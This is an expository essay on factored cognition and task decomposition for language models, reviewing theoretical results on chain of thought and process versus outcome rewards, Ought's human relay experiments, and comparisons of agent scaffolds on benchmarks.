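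| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup problem, and perhaps more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In these results, the numbers inside the network can have slightly more digits as the text gets longer. The constructions that show what written steps can do also use an idealised form of attention, which splits its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and gives the rest none. They normalise values between layers in a slightly non-standard way.

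Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention fetches the two earlier values that the gate needs, and the rest of the layer applies AND, OR or NOT to them. Writing helps because each written value enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again. Earlier work had found that models told to write a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered at once. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to dots carrying no results forward.

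Li and colleagues found that a transformer without written steps is even weaker when its numbers have fixed precision. It can then solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that remains when circuits have no MAJORITY gates, so it can't tell whether the number of 1s in a long enough string is odd or even. In this setting, the advantage of written steps doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

They also trained transformers from scratch on the cup problem and three others. One group answered directly. A second learned to write the arrangement after each shuffle and could read what it had written. The third, called "hint", had to predict the same partial results during training but could not read them, which tests whether the extra labels alone explain any improvement. On the cup problem, only the models with a chain of thought did well. The others mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected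 from guessing among five options. On addition modulo 7, which circuits can do in parallel, shallow models with hints did well on moderately long inputs.

How many written steps are enough? Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that no fixed polynomial allowance suffices for everything in P. For any r(n) ≥ n that meets some mild conditions, and any ε > 0,

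CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

For example, some problems cannot be solved with about n² tokens but can be solved with about n^2.02. The proof shows that such problems exist, but it gives no reason to think they resemble programming or research.

### What this implies about real models

The theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so the limits they place on a fixed-depth network may only matter for very long inputs. In the cup problem, two neighbouring shuffles can always be combined into one, so a list of 1,000 becomes 500, then 250, and is down to one after ten rounds. If a network needed two layers per round, 20 layers would be enough for 1,000 shuffles, and 100 layers could in principle handle about a quadrillion. Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. Li and colleagues tested one in which the network must square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by p,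 and repeat. Cryptographers rely on the belief that, for suitable p, nobody can do this much faster than one squaring at a time, though the version in the experiment doesn't quite meet their conditions.

Short chains are also easier to do without than long ones. A model that writes ten binary tokens can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one whose tokens are consistent with each other. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a chain of length log n adds almost nothing. Their result fits Habryka's forecast for easy questions, where models learn to do internally the few steps they used to write. The argument fails for long chains, because a thousand binary tokens can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences.

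Theory therefore gives some support to Christiano's forecast of a growing gap, provided that frontier tasks contain long serial computations and models remain standard transformers. A network with recurrent depth would have more opaque serial depth, and the bound as stated would not apply to it. The theorems do not support the forecast that people will be able to follow the steps. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the chain of thought is a string of zeros and ones that nobody could interpret without a diagram of the circuit. The results also do not distinguish one model that reasons at length from many that pass messages, since both write down intermediate results.

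These results all concern which functions a model can compute with some setting of its weights. They do not establish whether training would find that setting.

### When labelled steps make a task learnable

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua studied decomposition with a problem about parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. A learner sees strings of d bits, each labelled with the parity of the 1s in some fixed half of the positions, but isn't told which half.

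If d = 8 and the hidden positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the string 11001101 has the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 in those positions. Three of them are 1s, so the label is "odd". A learner trained end to end gets only that label. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. A nearly correct guess does no better than chance. For example, guessing 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives the right label only when bits 7 and 8 are equal, which happens for half of all strings. Gradient descent improves a model through small changes that reduce its error, and here almost no small change does.

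A teacher can now add two labels before the final one: the parity of bits 2 and 3, which is odd, and the parity of bits 5 and 8, which is even. The learner can work on each label separately, with only 28 pairs of positions to consider. Only the right pair matches its label every time. The two labels, odd and even, combine to give the final answer, odd. For 32 bits, the teacher supplies 14 intermediate labels, and the learner has 496 pairs to consider for each of the first eight.

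Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, learns the task to any desired accuracy in a number of gradient updates polynomial in d. Without the labels, the error stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in d. This lower bound applies to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data for each update. Updates on single examples can avoid the bound if the network starts from a specially constructed setting.

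The paper then extends the positive result to every problem in P. A polynomial-size circuit can solve any such problem, so a teacher can label the output of every gate, and each gate depends on only a few earlier values. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these problems cannot be learned by any polynomial-time algorithm that sees only inputs and final answers.

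In training, the learner reads the correct earlier labels, but afterwards it reads its own, which might be wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. If each of 15 predictions is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

The proof is about recurrent networks, but Wies and colleagues saw the same gap in a transformer the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model. It learned 32-bit parity easily with intermediate labels, but had learned nothing without them after more than two million training steps.

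This is the strongest formal result in favour of decomposition, but neither side proposes the method that fails in the theorem. The unaided learner there writes no steps, whereas a language-model agent trained on final results can write any intermediate text before developers score its result. The agent's pretraining data also include millions of worked solutions, which amount to a great deal of intermediate supervision. The successful learner depends on a teacher who already knows how to break the problem down. Wies and colleagues leave open how few intermediate labels would be enough and which practical tasks need them.

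### When rewards for results are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from one score for a whole series of steps doesn't take exponentially more examples than learning from a score for each step, though intuitively it should take many more.

Suppose a firm's vans drive from a warehouse to a depot by road A or B, then on to a shop by road C or D, and the firm records only total times. A then C takes 50 minutes, A then D takes 70, and B then C takes 40. Taking B instead of A saves ten minutes, so B then D should take 60, even though no van has driven that route. With 20 stages and two roads at each, there are 1,048,576 routes but only 40 roads, and records that cover every road can be enough to predict the time of every route.

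The theorem concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a developer has N recorded attempts of H steps each and can't collect more. The developer chooses, from a set ℛ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the function whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals. Let C be the largest factor by which a new policy (a way of choosing actions) visits any combination of situation and action more often than the recorded policy did. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the new policy is at most a constant times

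H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / N )

After filling in the missing step rewards in this way, the developer can run any algorithm that needs them. The bound is polynomial, but for a fixed error and a fixed C, the number of examples N that it requires grows with H³, so a task ten times as long may need a thousand times as many examples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, gives a compatible result, in which step-by-step supervision reduces the number of examples needed for a chain of n steps by a factor of about n/ln n, or 6.7 for 20 steps.

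The proof by Jia and colleagues relies on situations like the depot, which many attempts reach by different paths and after which the path no longer matters. A language model that keeps everything in its context is never in such a situation, because its situation before each token is the whole text so far, which only one path can have produced. When they discuss training on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, covering every situation is much the same as covering every complete attempt. Their favourable bound then becomes much weaker. Context-hiding decomposition might strengthen it again, because a subagent that sees only a short assignment can be in the same situation in thousands of different projects. If so, hiding context would make it easier to learn from final results, a benefit neither man mentioned in 2023.

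In the online setting, the agent explores and gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) again shows that final rewards are nearly as good as step rewards if a single dataset could cover everything the agent's possible policies might do. But it also gives a family of two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, d, if the agent sees only the total reward. With a reward after each step, about d² attempts are enough.

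None of this contradicts the parity result, because the offline theorem covers only the number of examples needed, not the difficulty of computing anything from them. In the parity puzzle, the final labels contain all the information a learner needs. Each example is an equation in d unknowns, so d independent examples determine the hidden positions, and a short program can solve for them. Gradient descent still fails because it has no path to the solution. Jia and colleagues assume that the developer can find the best-fitting reward function, but that step could be infeasible.

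End-to-end training therefore depends heavily on the model's initial ability. If the model already solves a problem once in 50 attempts, training can reinforce that success, but if every attempt fails, the score stays the same whatever the model changes. Pretraining on human reasoning may provide the initial ability, though the theorems give little information about how often it does.

Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can compute step rewards from final results if they can restart a model from any point. For example, if a model succeeds 40% of the time from a half-finished proof and 70% of the time after adding a certain line, the line's reward is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, called its *advantage*. Training on advantages has the same best policy as training on final results, whereas using the 0.7 itself as the reward can lead to a worse one. Although people often call training on advantages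 process supervision, it isn't process-based in Christiano's sense, because an unintelligible line that raises the success rate to 70% gets the same reward as a clear one.

### How errors multiply and how voting removes them

A simpler problem is that errors compound over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. It then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task 0.004% of the time.

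If better training raises p from 99% to 99.9%, success on 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. An agent can also reach 37% with p still at 99% if it catches and reverses 90% of its mistakes in time, because its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The formula pⁿ therefore underestimates success on tasks where mistakes are visible and reversible, such as writing a program with good tests.

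Decomposition offers another remedy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model for the same step several times and accept the first answer to lead every other by k votes. Assume that there are only two candidate answers and that the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains m wrong votes, it contains m + k right ones, and its probability is

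p^(m+k) · (1 − p)^m

Swap every vote in the sequence, and the wrong answer wins by k, with probability

(1 − p)^(m+k) · p^m

The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever m is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. Since one of them eventually wins,

P(right) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99% and k = 3, the odds of getting a step right are 99³ to 1, or about one error in 970,000 steps. A run of a thousand steps then succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a run of a million succeeds about 36% of the time. Raising k to 4 increases the success rate for a million steps to 99%. This takes only about three samples per step for k = 3 and four for k = 4.

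The voting has to happen at each step. If a model writes out all 1,000 steps before anyone compares answers, only about one attempt in 23,000 is entirely right, and the right answer may never get a second vote. This is a good formal argument for dividing a task into pieces that someone can check separately, but not yet for hiding context, since a program could also resample each step with the full history in view. Meyerson and colleagues hide context because they expect a long history to distract the model and lower p. They also assume that someone has defined the steps in advance. Their method, which they used on a puzzle of over a million moves, needs the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step.

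An average accuracy of 99% per step doesn't ensure that voting works. Suppose one step in a thousand has misleading wording, so that the model gets it right only 10% of the time, and the other steps are just good enough to keep the average at 99%. On the misleading step, voting with k = 3 picks the right answer with probability 0.1³/(0.1³ + 0.9³), or about 0.14%. Only about 37% of 1,000-step tasks contain no such step, so the success rate is about 37% instead of 99.9%. A larger k doesn't help, because the votes all respond to the same wording and are therefore correlated. Meyerson and colleagues try to reduce this correlation by discarding answers with signs of confusion, such as the wrong format, but this works only if the shared mistake produces such a sign.

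Hidden context can cause correlated errors. In the drinks-tax pipeline, a hundred calls with the same form and the same city study would probably all report the inflated figure, making the vote nearly unanimous.

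## Experiments with people who each see one piece

Ought tested factored cognition on people before language models could reason well enough to try it. It had to keep any one person from grasping the whole problem, so it limited how long each person worked in its first experiment and how much each person could read in a later one.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested a game in which programmers solve a problem in relay. Ought ran it from September to November 2018, using mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The relay ended when a player computed the correct answer,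 which the website could check.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem, so solo programmers with the same total time would probably have solved far more than a tenth of them. But Ought didn't run that comparison, and the hours were unevenly spread. Fifteen problems had five players or fewer, so each got at most 50 minutes.

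The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code that mishandled the first digit of a number was never fixed. To find the error, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. On other problems the notes grew to ten pages, and one participant recalled spending a whole turn just reading. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

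Every player in the relay could look at the whole problem and all the notes, so it wasn't context-hiding decomposition in the strict sense, but players didn't have time to take everything in.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested a task that did hide context, in which people judged claims about film reviews they hadn't read. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

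Each judge saw one step of the argument. Some judges saw a subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttal, from a review that could be as long as 5,000 characters, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. The procedure accepted the main claim only if the judges' combined estimate passed a threshold at every step.

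Ought analysed 49 of these arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the threshold and the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data, and with a less favourable choice, accuracy fell to just under 60%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. A simpler version, with quotes attached directly to the main claim, scored 65%, also with settings chosen after seeing the data. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that splitting the argument further helped.

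Some errors came directly from the missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. The reviewer mentioned elsewhere that one of them had graduated from college, but the rebutting expert had trouble fitting enough of this into 200 characters. In other cases, the evidence for a true claim was spread over two paragraphs, and no single sentence was convincing alone.

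Judges also missed gaps in the arguments they did see. One main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that its politics was what pleased the reviewer, who in fact admired its artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert could only quote the review, so they couldn't point out the gap. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed under one of the less favourable settings.

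Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for a true claim to pass, because each step adds another chance of a mistaken rejection. If judges approve 80% of valid steps, an argument with four valid steps passes only 41% of the time. The arguments in the experiment averaged about four steps, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's staff had chosen claims that suited short arguments, so more typical claims might have been harder.

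### Early versions with language models

At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied decomposition to novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Christiano was one of the team's two managers. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, while the books averaged more than 100,000. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until only one summary remained. It also saw as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, to give it some context.

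People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model was given, and the reward for one summary did not affect the others. This is process-based training in Christiano's sense. It saved a lot of labour, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

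The project also gave some support to Christiano's preference for reinforcement learning over imitation. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 written summaries. Collecting a comparison also took about a third as long as collecting a written summary.

To test the system, labellers read the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries of any of the pieces, because errors accumulated with each round of summarising.

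In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also described a harder case, a novel that builds up resentment through many small details. If each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, the final summary can't mention the resentment, however good the model is at the last step. They did not train an end-to-end system for comparison. They thought it would probably be infeasible, because the time people spent producing about 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

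*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought built pipelines that answer questions about scientific papers. The researchers started with a program that picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and asked a language model to answer from it. They compared its answers with known correct ones, traced each error to the step that caused it, and split or rewrote that step. They repeated this until the results were good enough or time ran out.

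| Question about a paper | Starting pipeline | Refined pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 55% | 86% |
| How many participants kept to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

Some of these test sets were small. For example, the number of correct placebo descriptions rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. A simple keyword search also scored 94% on whether a trial used a placebo, though only 10% on what the placebo was.

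Ought's researchers noticed that they themselves listed the groups in a trial and then checked whether one of them received a placebo, so they built the same steps into the placebo pipeline. These steps had almost no effect. Nearly all the improvement came from a simpler method that asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. On the question about adherence to treatment, the original pipeline wrongly reported 51 times that the paper gave no information, each time after picking a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Adding a step to discard redundant paragraphs lowered accuracy on that question from 61% to 54%.

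Reppert and colleagues concluded that their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long texts. Context length seriously limited the models of 2021 and 2022. By 2024, developers were selling models that accepted 200,000 tokens or more, enough for most novels and nearly any paper. This removed much of the need for decomposition pipelines. Research agents that choose what to search for and read have since taken over much of the remaining work. Reppert and colleagues had half expected this. They thought decomposition was ahead only because models were weak, and that without better tools for building pipelines, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

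### Two readings of the poor results

Wentworth thought the relay confirmed that people are bad at splitting up hard problems. A participant had told him that players kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the problem alone in one turn. If so, some of the four successes weren't examples of decomposition. On at least one problem, though, players built on each other's work and quickly reached the answer.

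Rohin Shah had also expected the relay to go badly, but he remained hopeful about decomposition for AI. Before anyone played, he predicted how long a relay would take to solve a puzzle about rearranging the digits of cube numbers. Shlegeris thought he could probably solve it alone in five hours, and Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, or more than 250 hours and 1,500 turns. He thought players would need a long time to develop good strategies for working together, and later wrote that he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

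Turn length matters so much because every player has to catch up first. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, while a 30-minute turn leaves 22, eleven times as much. But longer turns make the experiment a weaker test of factored cognition. With 90 minutes each, most players could have solved their problem without splitting it. A better defence of factored cognition would be evidence that players improve with practice while turns stay short. The relay provides no such evidence, because most of the volunteers worked on only a few problems.

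The relay's failure should not change anyone's mind much, since both sides expected it. Suppose failure was 95% likely if hard problems can't be split into parts that people can solve separately, and 85% likely if they can but strangers need practice. The failure then multiplies the odds that the critics are right by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Ought drew a similarly weak conclusion, that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone.

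In later work with models, Reppert and colleagues roughly doubled some scores by improving their pipeline over several rounds. This supports the defenders, because it shows that a first attempt at splitting a task can score far below what is possible. The error about the marriage proposal supports the critics, because that model had been trained on thousands of passages and still failed when the passage didn't contain what it needed. More training in summarising wouldn't have helped, though a better-written assignment might have.

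Meyerson and colleagues' solution to the million-step puzzle shows that very small turns can be enough once someone has defined the steps, but it doesn't show whether workers can find good steps themselves. Trained orchestrators are a more direct test because they get the practice that Ought's volunteers lacked. If they still do no better than a single agent that sees everything and uses the same amount of computation, inexperience will be a much less plausible explanation for the relay's failure.

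### What carries over from people to models

An experiment with people is better evidence about models when it succeeds than when it fails. If people who each see one piece can solve a problem together, some way of splitting it must leave enough information in each piece, and equally skilled models could use the same split. But people may fail for reasons that don't apply to models. A model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, its copies can work in parallel, and, as Shah argued, developers can train them all at once to work together. However, copies tend to overlook the same things, whereas a new player in a relay might notice a mistake that the last one missed, although none of the 41 players fixed the faulty line.

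The experiment on arguments applies most directly to human oversight. Ought's judges did much the same job as an overseer in process-based training, and they often approved steps with evidence missing. If overseers also approved such steps, training would reward a model for arguments whose gaps are hard to see.

Hiding context from a model is also harder than hiding it from a person. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 a standard set of questions about novels and film scripts without any of the text. It still achieved record scores on most measures, presumably because it remembered material from pretraining. They had tested their summaries on books from 2020 because the model could not have seen those in training. On older books, a model that sees only one page may already know how the story ends, so its success would be weak evidence that the page was enough.

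## Experiments that change the decomposition and keep the model fixed

No two of Ought's relays had the same players, so nobody could say how much a bad result owed to the players and how much to the ten-minute turns. With language models, a researcher can run an identical model in two different scaffolds. If S(M, A) is the share of tasks that model M solves in scaffold A, then switching from scaffold B to scaffold A changes the result by

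S(M, A) − S(M, B)

Both runs use the same weights, so any difference in performance must come from the scaffold or from chance. That difference may still have nothing to do with decomposition, because two scaffolds usually differ in several ways at once.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a research agent gives the ministry a poor estimate for the drinks tax, and its developers want to improve it without retraining the model. They could improve the prompt by adding an instruction to check whether each study covers a whole country. They could add tool access by giving the model a calculator, or manage the context by removing each paper once the model has taken notes on it. They could also use context-hiding decomposition, in which a fresh copy of the model reads each paper without seeing the ministry's question.

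In 2023, Habryka challenged only decomposition that hides context, which he had not seen beat good prompting on any task that wasn't very contrived. Christiano's description of agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* is much wider, and all four changes can produce an agent that fits it.

A clean test of context hiding would use two scaffolds with the same subtasks, instructions, tools and amount of computation. In one, the model would receive only the subtask it is solving, and in the other it would also receive the whole problem. Researchers rarely run this test, and more often compare a plain prompt with a system that took weeks to tune.

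### What the early experiments found

In 2022, Google researchers introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model splits a problem into easier ones, solves the easiest first and adds each answer to the prompt for the next. They tested it on SCAN, a benchmark that requires translating commands such as "look twice after jump" into actions, in this case JUMP LOOK LOOK. With 14 worked examples in the prompts, the model got at least 99% right, compared with 16% for the same model with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Specialised systems for SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples. Decomposition produced a large gain, but each step had access to the earlier answers. A small set of grammar rules also generates every SCAN command, so Habryka could fairly have called the task contrived.

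Voyager, a Minecraft agent, uses separate language-model calls to propose the next goal, write a program to reach it, and check whether the program worked. A library stores the successful programs for later use. Replacing the proposed goals with random ones reduced the number of distinct items the agent discovered by 93%, and removing the check reduced it by 73%. The scaffold clearly mattered, but these ablations don't isolate the effect of giving each part a limited view, because a sensible plan and feedback would also help a single model working in one context.

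Researchers at Anthropic came close to a clean test of decomposition in 2023. They had a model break a question into subquestions and answer them in one of two ways. In the first, the model kept all the subquestions and answers in a single context. In the second, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context and then combined the answers. Separate contexts protect the answers from irrelevant hints. If the original question mentions that the user favours answer B, that hint is missing from the subquestion's context and can't bias the answer towards B.

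Factored decomposition made the stated reasoning more faithful, but its answers were somewhat less accurate than those from ordinary chain of thought. For questions that fit easily into one context, hiding most of the context therefore reduced accuracy slightly and helped oversight. This supports Christiano's reasons for wanting such systems more than it supports his forecast about their performance.

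### Inputs too long for one context

Ought's pipelines for scientific papers helped mostly by making better use of long texts, and decomposition still works best on long texts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that keeps a long prompt outside the model's context. The model writes code to search the prompt, cut it into pieces and call itself on the pieces. The model decides where to cut, and each call receives only its own piece, so this is context-hiding decomposition.

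The scaffold handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model's context window. With GPT-5 on four kinds of long-context task, Zhang and colleagues report median improvements of 26% over compaction, which summarises older text to make room, and 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at comparable cost. These are relative gains, so a 26% improvement would raise a score of 50% to 63%. The scaffold also did much better than plain frontier models on shorter prompts, so a model can use a document badly even when it fits in the context window.

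The largest improvement, 130%, was over CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing code and in this comparison could also call the model on subtasks. Since both systems could delegate, delegation alone can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from keeping the long prompt out of the main context, which is a form of context management. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the separate calls. It still meets Habryka's challenge reasonably well, because people often need answers from very long documents and the systems it was compared with included strong scaffolds.

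### Long chains of simple steps

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, completed a task of over a million steps without an error by giving each step to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, in which a player moves a stack between three pegs one disc at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the strategy for choosing the next move, and returned a move and the new position.

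Much of the reliability came from voting on every step, which doesn't require hiding the history. Hiding the history did no harm here because the position contains everything relevant from it.

Most difficult work has no such compact summary. A programmer halfway through a project needs to know what the code looks like now, which designs the team tried and abandoned, and what the customer said about them. If the summary leaves one of these out, the next worker may repeat a mistake. A program of about ten lines can solve the puzzle, and the researchers supplied the strategy, so MAKER's result addresses Habryka's argument only for the kind of task he had excluded.

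### Remembering a long game

Changing the scaffold greatly raised a frontier model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% on a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

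This 37-point difference isn't evidence for decomposition, because context management determines what a player retains from its earlier moves, while the player still plays the whole game. If a discovery from the first level drops out of the context, the model has to make it again, so better retention could plausibly raise the score a great deal without splitting the task.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the scaffold either, even though both runs use the same weights. If OpenAI trained Astra with the same context-management features, the model would have learned to work with them, and the standard harness would be less like the setting it was trained in.

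### Fixed workflows and free loops

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 19 tasks. Two of them used tools and "pseudo-tools", which the program calls in the same way as tools, but which call the model with only the information the program passes in. In the fixed workflow, ordinary code decided which tools and pseudo-tools to call and in what order. In the free loop, a common design called ReAct, the model chose each call itself from the same set. The third method gave the model the whole problem in a single call, without tools.

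| Task | Fixed workflow | Free loop | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 93% |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 52% |
| Calculations from financial data | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| Applying tax rules | 50% | 15% | 11% |
| Tasks in a medical records system | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Planning a trip | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | 47% |
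| Cost per 100 tasks | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The workflow beat the loop on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less than half as much. The loop often failed because the model made malformed or mistaken tool calls. Both methods used the same pseudo-tools, so the comparison tests the effect of who chooses the order of the steps, not of context hiding. The result counts against a simple form of the bitter lesson, because workflows designed over six weeks by a group of mostly current and future master's students beat the model's own planning, at least for a model without special training on these tasks.

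The single call is closer to the baseline that Habryka had in mind, but the one in the table used a default prompt. When Kumar and colleagues tuned their one-call prompts, the average rose to 56%, as high as the free loop's. Much of the improvement came from instructions that gave the model a procedure to follow, so these prompts decomposed the task without hiding any of it from the model.

One-call prompts also can't do the medical records tasks or the retail customer service benchmark, because both require real tools. If the tuned prompts did no better than the default ones on these two, they averaged about 62% on the other 17 tasks, compared with 63% for the workflows. Nearly all of the workflows' advantage over good prompting would then come from tool access. This estimate is rough, since the tuned prompts might have done better on the two tool-heavy benchmarks and worse elsewhere. In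 either case, the full eight-point difference combines the effects of tools and decomposition.

Kumar and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write workflows and revise them after inspecting their failures. On eight tasks, the best combination of learned pseudo-tools and learned workflows averaged 76%, compared with 55% for the human-designed versions. The 76% is inflated because it takes the best of several rounds as measured on the evaluation questions themselves. On trip planning, accuracy rose from 21% to 100% because the optimiser replaced the language model with Python code that extracted the facts by pattern matching and then searched for a valid itinerary. On three sets of story puzzles where no such shortcut appeared, the same combination averaged 68%, up from 62%.

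Those programs replace the model's reasoning with ordinary software, which takes little compute and is in principle readable, although some programs ran to hundreds of steps. They also bypassed the pseudo-tools meant to make the reasoning easy to follow. Optimising a workflow for its results does no more to preserve a designer's decomposition than training a network on results does.

### When several agents do worse than one

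A 2025 Google study on scaling agent systems tested the division of work between agents more broadly. The researchers ran 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, with the same tools and total token budgets. They compared a single agent with groups whose agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or mixed these arrangements.

On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and neither needs the other's notes until the end. On a planning task based on crafting items in Minecraft, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Each crafting step uses up materials and changes what is possible next, so an agent without an up-to-date view of the whole inventory plans badly. The group also uses part of its budget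 for messages.

This result is close to what Steven Byrnes predicted from his experience of inventing devices, that adding workers helps when the work separates cleanly and hurts when every decision affects the others. The groups could exchange information, so the study doesn't test complete context hiding. But their loss on planning is hard to attribute to a lack of effort, because the single agent had no more tokens than they did.

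### Five scaffolds and 300 software issues

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim for scaffolds in *ReCreate*. They compared five agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o but had different prompts, workflows and tools. They tested them on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues for an agent to fix. The best agent solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one agent and only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the 37 issues the best agent missed but another solved are within the model's ability, and that a better scaffold could get the model to solve them.

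The conclusion needs a control, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Imagine running a single scaffold five times. Suppose the model always solves 48 of the issues, solves another 140 half the time, and never solves the remaining 112. One run solves 48 + 70 = 118 issues on average. An issue in the uncertain group has only a 1 in 32 chance of failing in all five runs, and the same chance of succeeding in all five. We should therefore expect

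solved at least once: 48 + 140 × 31/32 ≈ 184

solved every time: 48 + 140 × 1/32 ≈ 52

These are the figures for the five different scaffolds. The invented proportions don't measure GPT-4o, but they show that the overlap would look the same if every scaffold had the same chance of solving any given issue. Different scaffolds may lead the model to solve different problems, but the union and the intersection can't establish that they do. Running the best scaffold five times would be a better test. If those runs together reached 184, variety among the scaffolds would have contributed nothing.

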